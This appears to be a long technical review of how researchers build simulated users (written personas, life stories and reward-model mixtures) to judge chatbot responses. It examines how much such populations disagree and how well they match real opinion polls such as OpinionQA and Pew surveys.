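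The best-known source of one-line profiles is PersonaHub, a collection of just over a billion. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) made it by giving a language model passages from the web and asking who would be likely to read, write or like each one. A clinical guideline on injections for children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse. They then asked the model who is close to each persona, which added people who leave few traces online, such as the nurse's young patient.

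PersonaHub was meant to make training data more varied. An occupation is enough for that, because a model will write a different maths problem for a chemist than for a removal driver. But an occupation is often not enough to simulate a judge, because knowing that someone is a nurse reveals little about whether they like long answers or dry humour.

A profile can be a list of attributes, which lets the researcher match the population to census figures or change one attribute and keep the rest. The list can also include preferences about the answers. Profiles in *From Feelings to Metrics* can include 1-to-5 ratings of how important each quality of a response is, much like a weight vector written in words. However, the judge still decides what a 4 for one quality and a 2 for another mean for a particular pair of responses.

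Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) generated about 10,000 first-person life stories for *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, using prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". In one story, the narrator, now over 60, remembers going to school hungry. The day before payday, the narrator's mother would spend the child's whole allowance at the grocery store because she couldn't resist roses at 29 cents a stem. The narrator wanted bread and milk but never protested. A list of facts could record the narrator's age and poverty, but it would probably leave out the narrator's tenderness towards the mother and plain way of talking.

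Moon and colleagues gave up some control in return. They couldn't know in advance who would appear in a story, and many stories don't mention facts such as education. So they gave each narrator a demographic questionnaire, sampled several answers to each question, and selected the narrators who best matched the population they wanted. They tested the method on opinion surveys, not on choices between chatbot responses.

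They also made the unusual choice of using a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests in a single helpful voice. When Moon and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for life stories, they got short, vague and evasive ones. Kang and colleagues, from the same group at Berkeley, say that prompting instruction-tuned models with profiles is the dominant practice and argue that it produces stereotypes.

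Kang and colleagues found that pretrained models with 7 to 24 billion parameters predict what a person will write next in a conversation better than instruction-tuned ones do. A persona judge has the different task of comparing two texts and following instructions, and instruction tuning should help with that. Their best system relies on this too, with a pretrained model writing several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model picking one.

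Wang and colleagues built a tree of 8,496 kinds of personal attribute from conversations with chatbots. Their program draws each new person's age, gender, occupation and location from tables, so that the language model's defaults don't determine them. The model then infers the person's values and writes up to three episodes from their life. Next, the program picks further attributes from the tree, and the model fills in each one to fit the profile so far. Half of these attributes are closely related to the core of the profile and the rest are more distant, a mix that is meant to prevent a stereotype. A finished profile has about 200 attributes.

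When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o list the attributes in each profile, it found only some of them, about 51 on average, compared with 4 for PersonaHub. They also had models write personal advice for their simulated people, such as a plan for a two-week holiday. The advice improved as profiles grew to between 200 and 250 attributes, then got worse at 300. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because one of the ten criteria counts how many attributes the advice uses.

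Castricato and colleagues found another sign that long profiles are hard to use. Models wrote better answers for PERSONA's people when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. Both findings concern writing, but a judge also has to pick out the two or three relevant facts from a long text.

A longer profile doesn't necessarily make an invented person more realistic. If a one-line profile omits diet, the judge guesses it when comparing the cake with the steakhouse. When a longer profile does include diet, that detail is usually a guess too, made earlier by another model. Having it written down makes the user more consistent and lets the researcher read and correct it.

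When a real participant writes the profile, the researcher can check the model's verdict by asking that participant to judge the same pair of responses, a check that is impossible when the person is invented. *Synthia* (2025) falls between these cases, because a language model builds its profiles from real people's social media posts.

Real people's self-descriptions also have gaps, since someone who writes a few sentences about themselves is unlikely to mention how they feel about bullet points. *PERSONAJUDGE* uses a person's past judgments instead, partly because earlier evidence it cites shows that descriptions can be too sparse to predict that person's preferences on a particular task.

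### Persona judges in 2026

One-line profiles are still in use. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares routers, programs that decide which of several chatbots should answer a question. To test whether routers can adapt to individual users, it uses 200 profiles from PersonaHub, such as "A 41-year-old scientist from London who loves hiking." Two chatbots chosen at random answer each question without seeing the profile, and DeepSeek-V3.1, playing the persona, picks a winner or declares a tie.

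In this test, the best personalised router scored 68.8%, while a router that always picked the chatbot with the best overall record scored 66.4%. The small gap suggests that the one-line profiles seldom changed the verdict, although the personalised routers may have learned too little about each persona.

At the other extreme, *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) created 8.3 billion profiles with up to 1,290 attributes each and released about a million. Some 600,000 of those released draw on real people's biographies, product reviews, survey answers or PRISM profiles. The simulated people answer surveys, talk to chatbots and try out websites and apps, so comparing responses is only one of their possible tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 play them. In 366 of 400 test runs (91.5%), the model showed a behaviour the profile called for or avoided one it ruled out. This is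 good evidence that these models follow what is in a profile, but it doesn't test how they fill in what the profile leaves out.

Profiles are now plentiful. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists two other public collections, Nemotron-Personas-USA and PersonaGen-1M, with about a million profiles each.

Researchers have not settled on a standard judge, and many use models well behind the newest. *PERSONAJUDGE*, published in July 2026, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. The lack of a standard judge makes results harder to compare, because the judge fills in whatever the profile leaves out. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 as both writer and judge partly so that later researchers could test their chatbots against the same preferences. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model could change the preferences of all 1,586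 personas in PERSONA, even if their profiles stayed the same.

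## Which method produces users who disagree more?

In PersonalLLM's own comparison, reward-model mixtures disagreed with each other roughly twice as much as written personas did. But the personas' votes came from a reward model, which doesn't use profiles well, so the result may not hold for the persona judges researchers use now.

### A vote on eight answers

Zollo and colleagues had simulated users choose a favourite among the eight responses to each of the 1,000 test prompts. The users were 1,000 mixtures at each of three values of α and, for comparison, 500 one-line personas drawn at random from PersonaHub. To get a persona's choice, the researchers prompted the reward model FsfairX to score the responses for that person and took the highest-scoring one.

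The mixtures disagreed more than the personas. One response won a majority of the mixtures' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for the personas. At least five of the eight responses got a vote on roughly 60% of prompts for the mixtures and 30% for the personas. The personas gave most of their votes to four of the eight chatbots, while the mixtures spread theirs more widely.

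At low α, each base model largely determines the preferences of about a tenth of the users, so a response wins a majority only if at least six base models score it highest. If the cost model's scores have the wrong sign, that error alone could reduce a response's share from 55% to 45%.

Zollo and colleagues examined which features and prompts divided the simulated users, but only for the mixtures. Those users differed over formality and disagreed more about opinions and poems than about facts. The personas may have disagreed about the same things less often, or about different things.

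### One reward model against ten

FsfairX is one of PersonalLLM's ten base reward models, so the experiment compared users built from all ten models with users built from FsfairX plus a line of text. If that text had no effect, all 500 personas would have voted identically on every prompt. The text had some effect, but the concentration of votes on four chatbots suggests that FsfairX's scores determined most of the votes.

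This is expected, since developers don't train reward models to judge on behalf of a particular persona, such as a paediatric nurse. Adding any text to the prompt may also shift the scores slightly, so some of the disagreement between personas may be unrelated to what their profiles say. A researcher could test this by replacing the profiles with irrelevant sentences of the same length and repeating the vote.

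The difference in population size matters less. If a fraction p of users favour a response, the chance that at least one of n users votes for it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A response that one user in 100 favours is almost certain to get a vote from either 500 or 1,000 users. If only one user in 1,000 favours it, the chance is 39% with 500 users and 63% with 1,000. Having fewer personas therefore probably reduced the number of responses that got any votes, but it can't explain why one response so often won a majority of the personas' votes.

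### From favourites to pairs

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement on pairs of responses. For PersonalLLM, they used eight of the reward models as users, without mixing them. They called a pair highly controversial ("strongly contested" in the table) if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. That takes three dissenters among eight users but only two among five or six.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs | Majority-vote accuracy |
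|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

The eight reward models disagreed on 87% of the pairs, but on 71% of all pairs only one or two models differed from the rest. Mixtures of these models can disagree only on that same 87%, because they always agree on a pair when all eight models do.

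Users who rarely split strongly on pairs can still give no response a majority, as happened here on half of the prompts. Suppose 40% of users rank the Naples answer first, the Colosseum second and Milan third. Another 30% rank the Colosseum first, then Naples, then Milan, and the last 30% rank Milan first, then Naples, then the Colosseum. All users rank the other five answers lower and in the same order. No answer is the first choice of a majority, yet the users disagree on only 3 of the 28 possible pairs. If a chatbot always gave the Naples answer, only 30% of users would prefer the Colosseum answer, and only 30% would prefer the Milan one. The vote on eight answers therefore makes the population look more divided than the pairwise comparisons used to train a chatbot do.

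PersonalLLM has a larger share of contested pairs than the Reddit annotators, but only partly because its group is larger. If we picked five of its eight reward models at random, they would contest between 60% and 79% of pairs on average, still above the annotators' 49%. They would strongly contest between 11% and 39%, a range that includes the annotators' 27%. So the reward models disagree more often than the annotators did, but they may not split more evenly when they disagree.

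Much of the disagreement also comes from one reward model, which disagreed with the majority on about 67% of pairs. Since only 16% of pairs had three or more dissenters, this model was the only dissenter or one of two on at least 51% of all pairs. Without it, the share of contested pairs could fall as low as 20%.

This user agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Dong and colleagues treat it as a minority viewpoint, but a user with unusual tastes should still agree with the majority whenever one answer is plainly better. A cost model with the wrong sign would produce similarly low agreement. If the eight include PersonalLLM's cost model, reversing its scores might raise agreement from 33% to about 67%, which would remove a large part of the population's disagreement.

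### How much do real people disagree?

Some human disagreement is just inconsistency. If the five Reddit annotators had identical tastes but each picked the wrong summary on one pair in ten, they would contest 41% of pairs and strongly contest 8%. The actual figures are 49% and 27%. Such errors could therefore explain most of the contested pairs, but not most of the strongly contested ones. The rest could come from real differences in taste, or from summaries so similar that every annotator chooses inconsistently between them.

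The annotators compared summaries, which leave limited room for taste. People disagree much more about creative writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) concludes that when agreement is close to chance, the majority vote depends on who happened to be asked. Majority-vote accuracy is then not very informative.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, report what looks like much stronger evidence of human disagreement. They studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. They ranked the chatbots using each user's votes alone, then compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

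Gârbacea and colleagues computed the rankings in two ways. With Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts two ratings after each vote, the correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43. With ratings fitted by the Bradley-Terry formula, it averaged only 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people.

But each user's ranking of 20 chatbots rests on few votes. Users averaged 59 queries and had to have voted at least 25 times. If a user cast 59 votes, each chatbot would appear in about six of them. Suppose all users had the same tastes and the chatbots' true win rates ran evenly from 20% to 80%. A win rate estimated from six votes would typically be off by 19 percentage points, about as much as the true rates differ from one another. A user's ranking would then correlate with the true one at about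 0.7, or about 0.5 for a user with 25 votes. On these assumptions, too few votes would explain at least half of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

The figure of 0.04 can't be relied on either, because the same votes gave 0.43 with Elo. If people's preferences had no relation to the overall ranking, their votes shouldn't show one under any rating system. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths preferences towards the aggregate, but a user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with that user's votes, so other people's opinions don't affect them.

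The Bradley-Terry ratings are more likely to be unreliable here. With two or three votes per chatbot, many chatbots will have won every vote or lost every vote, so the formula has no finite best rating for them. This would put some chatbots in the wrong order, but seems unlikely to remove nearly all of the correlation.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be real. Gârbacea and colleagues used the topics and style of people's queries to predict each person's Elo ratings, with 35% less error than predicting the average for everyone. But they measured this on only 18 users, and chose their neural network's design by its results on the same 18. The Arena data are consistent with real differences in taste, but they don't show that most people's rankings are unrelated to the overall one.

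### Persona judges that follow instructions

A written persona can strongly affect an instruction-following language model. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), researchers recorded which of two responses a model preferred, counting only verdicts that held when the order of the responses was swapped. For each response, the model also inferred a persona who would prefer it. With both personas in the prompt, the model switched 36% of the time if it had first picked the response labelled as better in the dataset, and 49% if it had picked the other. Because each persona was created to justify a particular response, a profile written without the question in mind would probably change fewer verdicts.

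*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compares labels from a mix of personas with labels from a single model. The average score from several judges correlated with the single model's labels at 0.89, but with the personas' labels at only 0.62. Squaring the correlations, the average score accounted for 79% of the variation in the single model's labels and 38% in the personas' labels. The personas' labels therefore depended much less on a shared idea of quality. We can't tell from the correlation whether the remaining variation came from differences in taste or from random noise.

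A fairer test of PersonalLLM's claim would have many persona judges with full profiles choose among the same responses as the mixtures. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a suitable design. GPT-4o played 1,500 PRISM participants using their own survey answers, and 50 of these simulated participants judged each pair of responses in both orders, for a total of about 110,000 preferences. Fifty verdicts on every pair show directly how evenly a population splits, so running the same procedure on PersonalLLM's responses would allow a fair comparison of the two methods.

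Persona judges show signs of being too similar to each other. In TutorDuel, two different language models playing the same students agreed on 81.4% of the 204 comparisons that Puech and colleagues also gave to human readers. The two human readers agreed on only 69.6%. So switching to another model may add less variety than switching to another person, although two readers are a very small sample.

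*From Feelings to Metrics* found a wider gap on personalised prompts. Language models agreed on every overall verdict, while people agreed on 40%. The researchers had selected these examples for high consensus, which probably explains the models' full agreement, and the human figure has a margin of 43 points either way. Models also agreed more often than people when rating individual qualities such as tone (92% versus 58%). Kirk and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's imitations of PRISM participants as far more homogeneous than the participants.

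### Why persona judges converge

Even a profile that bears on the question changes the verdict only if its effect is stronger than the language model's default. Suppose that, without a profile, the judge would pick the Naples answer with a probability of 88%. This is a lead of 2 in log-odds, the scale on which Bradley-Terry gaps add up. Suppose also that the profiles shift this lead by normally distributed amounts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the judge always gives its more likely answer, only 2.3% of the personas will choose the Colosseum answer, because only their profiles shift the lead towards it by more than 2. If the default were only 62%, a lead of 0.5, the same profiles would lead 31% of the personas to choose the Colosseum answer. Equally varied profiles therefore produce far more disagreement when the judge starts out closer to undecided.

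Language models can also share default preferences that people lack. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that language-model judges strongly favoured creative writing from reasoning models, even though most of the judges predated such models. The judges may have been responding to surface features such as sentence length. Personas played by these judges would probably have the same bias unless their profiles were strong enough to overcome it.

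Kang and colleagues trace much of the convergence to instruction tuning. They describe what a person writes next with this formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is what the writer says next, c is the conversation so far, and z is the writer's state, including personality, beliefs and mood. The formula amounts to choosing a writer who fits the conversation, then writing as that person. A pretrained model learns to do this from text by many different authors. After instruction tuning, the personality in z depends little on c.

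One study compared models before and after instruction tuning on five collections of conversations. A model that has learned how people write should assign human text about the same probability as text it generates itself. The pretrained models came close. The instruction-tuned ones assigned much higher probabilities to their own text than to human text, which suggests that they had narrowed to a small part of what people write.

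Pretrained models would not necessarily make more varied judges. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so a researcher might have to give it a story that ends just before a character says which answer she liked. Its verdicts might vary more because it simulated different people, or because its continuations often strayed from the question. The researcher would have to repeat the questions to tell which.

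### Disagreeing about the right things

Surveys show that simulated people can disagree both too much and too little. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) looked at opinions on abortion within many demographic groups. In 40% of the groups in a real American election survey, over 95% of people gave the same answer. When GPT-4 or the largest Llama model played the respondents, this was true of 80% of the groups.

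But personas often exaggerate differences between groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Bang, Kim and Min gave three language models the demographics and politics of real respondents to American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents'. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the respondents'. Within each party, the models' answers varied too little.

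The newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst on all these measures. Within parties, its answers had only 41% of the spread of human answers. It answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, which may have made the answers more consistent, but these results show no sign that more capable models solve the problem.

In preference data, a simulated population could look diverse because its liberals and conservatives always choose different answers, even though everyone within each group has the same taste. A chatbot could then personalise its answers to these simulated users just by finding out which party each one supports. With real people, it would also have to learn how those with the same politics differ.

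Researchers often try to increase variety by adding backstories or by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. Bang and colleagues found that these methods made the correlations more realistic, but largely by making the answers more random. For one model they tested, the simulated people's answers to a repeated question were only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of real people asked twice, ten days apart. A personalised chatbot can't learn anything lasting from disagreement that changes each time the question is asked.

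The researchers' own remedy is to give each persona fixed differences before asking it any questions. The program draws each persona's level of political interest, the importance it places on six values such as tradition and security, and its departures from the party line on particular issues. Personas with little interest in politics depart from the line most often. The researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities to make each persona more consistent, and adjust the totals to match published results for each party.

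When methods were compared at 90% of human reliability, this method best reproduced the correlations between issues for both open models on all three surveys, though two samples of real people still matched each other more closely. It resembles a reward-model mixture, which also gives each user a random but fixed set of weights.

A researcher can look for signs of stable preferences without repeating any questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) groups prompts by theme and divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 suggests a structured preference, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no visible difference. The ratio could help screen persona judges for noise, but it wouldn't detect a cost model with the wrong sign, because such a model could rank the wrong answers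 higher with perfect consistency.

Simulated users who never contradict themselves should disagree somewhat less than real people do. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied how far each person's answer to a survey question was from the average answer. They used two sets of answers from the same people, about four weeks apart, to estimate that 61% of the variance in these differences was stable. A simulator that reproduced only the stable part would have a standard deviation √0.61, or 78%, as large as the human one. The language model's was 58% as large in that survey, so its answers were too uniform even by this lower standard. In three other datasets, the corresponding figures were 49%, 63% and 99%.

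Simulated users can show the right amount of stable disagreement and still fail to match the individuals they represent. If we shuffled the answers to each question among the simulated people, the spread would stay the same, but the answers would no longer fit the individuals. Ahn and colleagues found a milder form of this mismatch after fine-tuning, which trains a model further on human answers. In one dataset, fine-tuning raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the part of the variance that the model captured in how particular people differ on particular questions fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

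PersonalLLM's mixtures don't represent named individuals, so the equivalent test is whether they disagree on the same prompts as real people. The mixtures disagree more about opinions and poems, which suggests that they do to some extent. Profiles may help persona judges most on questions that divide people. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models with personas generally predicted survey answers better on questions that divided people than on questions where people mostly agreed. Without personas, the reverse was true. The effect was weaker in the German surveys, and some combinations of model and survey showed the opposite pattern.

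Neither kind of user can express a preference on something if the available responses don't differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that even responses from different chatbots varied too little for researchers to learn people's preferences on two major dimensions of global values. PersonalLLM's eight responses also come from different chatbots, which may well share an outlook. If so, its users could disagree about style but not about values, and replacing the mixtures with better persona judges wouldn't change that.

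## Does either simulated population hold the opinions of a real one?

A simulated population can disagree as much as a real one and still hold different opinions. Researchers usually check this with opinion polls, since many real people have already answered them. PersonalLLM's mixtures scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to American poll answers, higher than any language model in the study that introduced the test. But a population that spread its answers evenly on every question might score nearly as well. On similar polls, language models given written life stories usually answer a little more like the public than those given lists of demographic facts, but a large gap remains.

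### How a mixture answers a poll

The questions come from OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. One question asks whether men and women are basically similar or different in their hobbies and personal interests.

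A reward model can only score text, so it can't answer by naming an option as a chatbot can. Zollo and colleagues don't explain how their simulated users chose, but the natural way is to treat each option as a response to the question. Each base reward model would score "Men and women are basically similar" and "Men and women are basically different", and the user would pick the option with the higher weighted total. The population's answer would be the share of users who pick each option.

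In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) scored options this way with seven reward models, each used alone. Two of them are also among PersonalLLM's ten. A single model has no population whose choices can be counted, so Yang turned its scores into percentages with a softmax, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options.

The representativeness score compares the simulated percentages with the human ones:

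score = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Dividing by N − 1, the longest possible move, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because most poll answers have an order. If everyone says "A great deal", an answer of "A fair amount" from the model is less wrong than "Not at all". They leave out refusals and place a final option such as "Neither" in the middle of the scale.

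The mixtures scored 0.839 for the whole US population. They scored at least as high as the language models for 59 of the 60 groups, including a tie with one model for people who call themselves very conservative. The exception was people who hadn't finished high school, for whom the mixtures scored 0.832 and ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.835.

All 60 comparisons use the same simulated population. Zollo and colleagues didn't build one set of users for Republicans and another for Democrats, so the result doesn't show that mixtures can imitate 59 groups separately. No single population could match both parties perfectly on questions that divide them.

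### What the score rewards

Suppose 40% of people choose the first of four ordered answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A simulated population split evenly across the answers would have to move half a step per person on average to match them. The longest possible move is three steps, so the even split scores 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.833. The table compares this score with those for other simulated answers and for a question on which people mostly agree.

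| Simulated answers | Score when people split 40/30/20/10 | Score when people split 80/10/5/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.833 | 0.617 |
| Everyone gives the commonest answer | 0.667 | 0.883 |
| Everyone gives the second answer | 0.733 | 0.683 |
| Human percentages in reverse order | 0.667 | 0.233 |

On the question that divides people, a simulated population that splits evenly across the answers scores better than one that always gives the most popular answer. A population that always gives the second answer also scores better than one that always gives the first, because the second is nearer the middle of the scale. An even split scores badly on the question where people mostly agree, so the value of spreading answers depends on how divided the public is across the whole set of questions.

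The language models' scores suggest that spreading answers across the options helps a model score well on OpinionQA. ada scored about 0.82 with most groups, while text-davinci-003, a much more capable model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored about 0.70. The gap more likely comes from text-davinci-003's answers being too lopsided than from ada understanding Americans better. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups; for example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. They warn against treating their dataset as "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

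### How much of the 0.839 is spread?

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 language models on 25 census questions. The models were strongly biased by the letter in front of an answer, often favouring "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, models without instruction tuning split almost equally between the answers to every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, though most people say no to that question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4 was closer to an equal split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

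On the Pew polls used in OpinionQA, the models seemed to agree most with the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. These were the poorest income group and, among political groups, moderates. People over 65 and widowed people were furthest from an even split in their categories, and earlier work had found that language models represented them poorly.

PersonalLLM's scores largely follow the same pattern. Among age groups, the mixtures did worst with people over 65 (0.818), and among marital groups, with the widowed (0.819). They did best with the lowest income group and with political moderates (0.838 for both). Religion fits the pattern less well, because Protestants and Catholics were closest to an even split but the mixtures scored highest with people of no particular religion. Still, how divided a group is seems to explain much of how well the mixtures appear to represent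 it.

A mixture of reward models can produce varied answers even when those answers don't reflect any opinions. Suppose each of the ten base reward models picks one of the four answers at random, and a tenth of the simulated users give each model's answer. On the question that splits real people 40/30/20/10, this population would score 0.82 on average.

Yang's results also fit this explanation. The level of agreement with people depended mainly on which reward model Yang tested, but the models tended to rank the demographic groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. A softmax turns a model's scores into percentages that range from nearly even when the scores are close together to nearly unanimous when they are far apart. The scale of a model's scores could therefore raise or lower its agreement with every group at once, while the order of the groups would depend on how divided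 each group is.

The mixtures' answers probably have some political content. Compared with ada, they scored 0.034 higher for liberals and 0.031 higher for people with postgraduate degrees, but only 0.007 higher for conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people in language models trained on human feedback, and most reward models also learn from human feedback. But ada's preference for certain letters could account for part of the difference.

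Zollo and colleagues don't report what an even split among each question's options would score on OpinionQA. If it were 0.82, the mixtures' 0.839 would close only about a tenth of the remaining distance to a perfect match. Anyone can compute the real figure from the poll data without running a model. A researcher could also shuffle the mixtures' percentages among the options of each question. If the score barely fell, it would reflect how widely the mixtures' answers are spread rather than which answers they favor.

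### Poll answers and taste in responses

Even a perfect score on OpinionQA would be little evidence of which chatbot responses the mixtures prefer. Zollo and colleagues chose OpinionQA because it covers a broad range of topics, as their prompts do, but its poll questions are about what people believe, while PersonalLLM is about which of eight good replies they like best. Someone who thinks men and women are basically different may still want a chatbot to present both views. Two people who agree on every poll question may disagree about whether they want jokes or bullet points in a chatbot's replies.

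The poll is also an unusual task for a reward model. Developers train these models on full replies to requests, so a bare statement like "Men and women are basically similar" is unlike most of their training data. A model might score it low because it's abrupt, or high because it sounds inoffensive. We couldn't infer from either score which holiday advice the model would favour.

Zollo and colleagues didn't run a more direct test, which would be to show real people the eight responses to a sample of PersonalLLM's prompts and compare their votes with the mixtures'.

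### Profiles that match the census

Researchers can write profiles that give a simulated population the same mix of ages, incomes and regions as a real one, as Castricato and colleagues did with census data for PERSONA. Matching demographics doesn't necessarily match preferences. A census can show how many retired teachers there are, but not which responses they would prefer, so the language model has to supply those preferences.

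*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having language models fill in the profiles. Two of the researchers had also worked on PersonalLLM. They began with 1,000 basic profiles for each US state, drawing traits such as age, sex and race in realistic combinations from census data. Language models then wrote three fuller versions of the profiles. The first added facts such as income and occupation, mostly chosen from fixed lists. The second also included open-ended traits such as politics and hobbies, and the third was a free-form description. Using six open models, the researchers made about a million profiles and asked how each simulated person would vote in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

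The basic census profiles came closest to the real results. The more of a profile a language model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions and then voted on their behalf, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the models' training data. It persisted when a different model cast the votes. Yi-34B, however, leaned strongly to the right.

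Since the census traits stayed the same, the drift must come from what the language models added. Li and colleagues found that the longer profiles were more emotional and cheerful. The free-form descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and showed few signs of hardship. A population of contented, civic-minded people will probably vote differently from a real one, and may also prefer warmer chatbot responses.

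The researchers saw similar shifts on questions of taste. As the profiles included more model-written detail, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper, less green one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Choosing a car or film is more like choosing between responses than voting is, but the researchers had no human answers for comparison. They also put 500 OpinionQA questions to the simulated people. The kind of profile again affected how closely the answers matched the public's, more on some topics than on others.

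### Life stories

Moon and colleagues tested their first-person life stories on three Pew surveys, using six to eight questions from each. They matched each story to a real respondent with similar traits and added that respondent's traits to the prompt. For comparison, they gave the same language model only the traits, either as a short biography or as a list of questions and answers.

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between Llama-3-70B's answers and those of the real respondents, where lower is better. The last column gives the distance between the answers of two random halves of the respondents, which is about as close as any simulation could come.

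| Survey topic | Better of the two demographic prompts | Life stories | Two halves of the respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

The life stories reduced the distance by 3% to 10%, which closed 4% to 14% of the gap to the best achievable result. With another model, Mixtral-8x22B, the same kind of story did worse than a plain biography on two of the three surveys. Stories written to fit a particular respondent's demographics did better than the biography on two surveys, but worse on the one about politics.

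Moon and colleagues report an improvement of up to 18%, much larger than these figures, but it appears to come from a different comparison, between stories matched to similar respondents and stories matched at random. On the biomedical survey, randomly matched stories had a distance of 0.270, worse than either demographic prompt. A detailed life story can therefore make the match to real opinions worse if it belongs to someone unlike the respondent.

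The stories were also less accurate for older people. The distance on the biomedical survey was 0.200 for respondents under 50 and 0.303 for those over 65. The model may have less information about older people, or it may spread its answers too evenly, which would produce the same pattern because older people's answers to Pew polls are further from an even split.

A simulated population can match the public on each question and still combine answers in ways real people don't. To check for this, Moon and colleagues measured how far the correlations between simulated answers were from those between human answers. On the biomedical survey, life stories barely reduced this distance for Llama-3-70B, from 1.11 with a plain biography to 1.07. The distance between two halves of the human respondents was 0.42.

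### Longer stories and newer tests

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, then tried much longer stories in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They had pretrained models answer a series of interview questions, keeping the earlier answers in context each time. A second language model removed answers that contradicted the story so far or drifted into text such as computer code. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the same procedure to create simulated Democrats and Republicans.

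One test used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. In eight of ten comparisons (five models, two parties), the interviews brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones than the earlier life stories did. Real partisans rated their own party about 1.6 points higher than their opponents rated it. With Mixtral-8x22B, that gap was 0.71 for the Democrats and 0.60 for the Republicans with the earlier stories, and 1.26 and 1.32 with the interviews, so the simulated partisans still disliked each other less than real ones do.

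GPT-4o, prompted with expert-style notes on each persona and told to reason step by step, came about as close on the Democrats (1.26) and closer on the Republicans (1.49). But its simulated partisans were too alike. The standard deviation of their ratings (each gap divided by its reported effect size) was only about half the human figure. A researcher who checked only the averages would have picked GPT-4o, even though Mixtral with interviews gave answers that were closer to the human ones overall.

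In another test, on how partisans think the other side sees them, filtering out inconsistent answers cut the distance from human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Lengthening the stories from about 600 to 2,100 words also helped.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that more model-written text made the results worse. But their profiles came from instruction-tuned models, which tend to write about agreeable people, while Kang and colleagues used pretrained models. Kang and colleagues also matched the stories to real respondents by party and compared the parties separately. Even if the models had written too many Democrats, this matching would have kept the right share of Republicans in the simulated sample. Profile length therefore probably matters less than which kind of model writes the profile and whether a researcher sets the most important traits.

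These models are now old, but newer ones have problems of their own. GPT-6.1-Sol, as Bang and colleagues found, exaggerates party differences.

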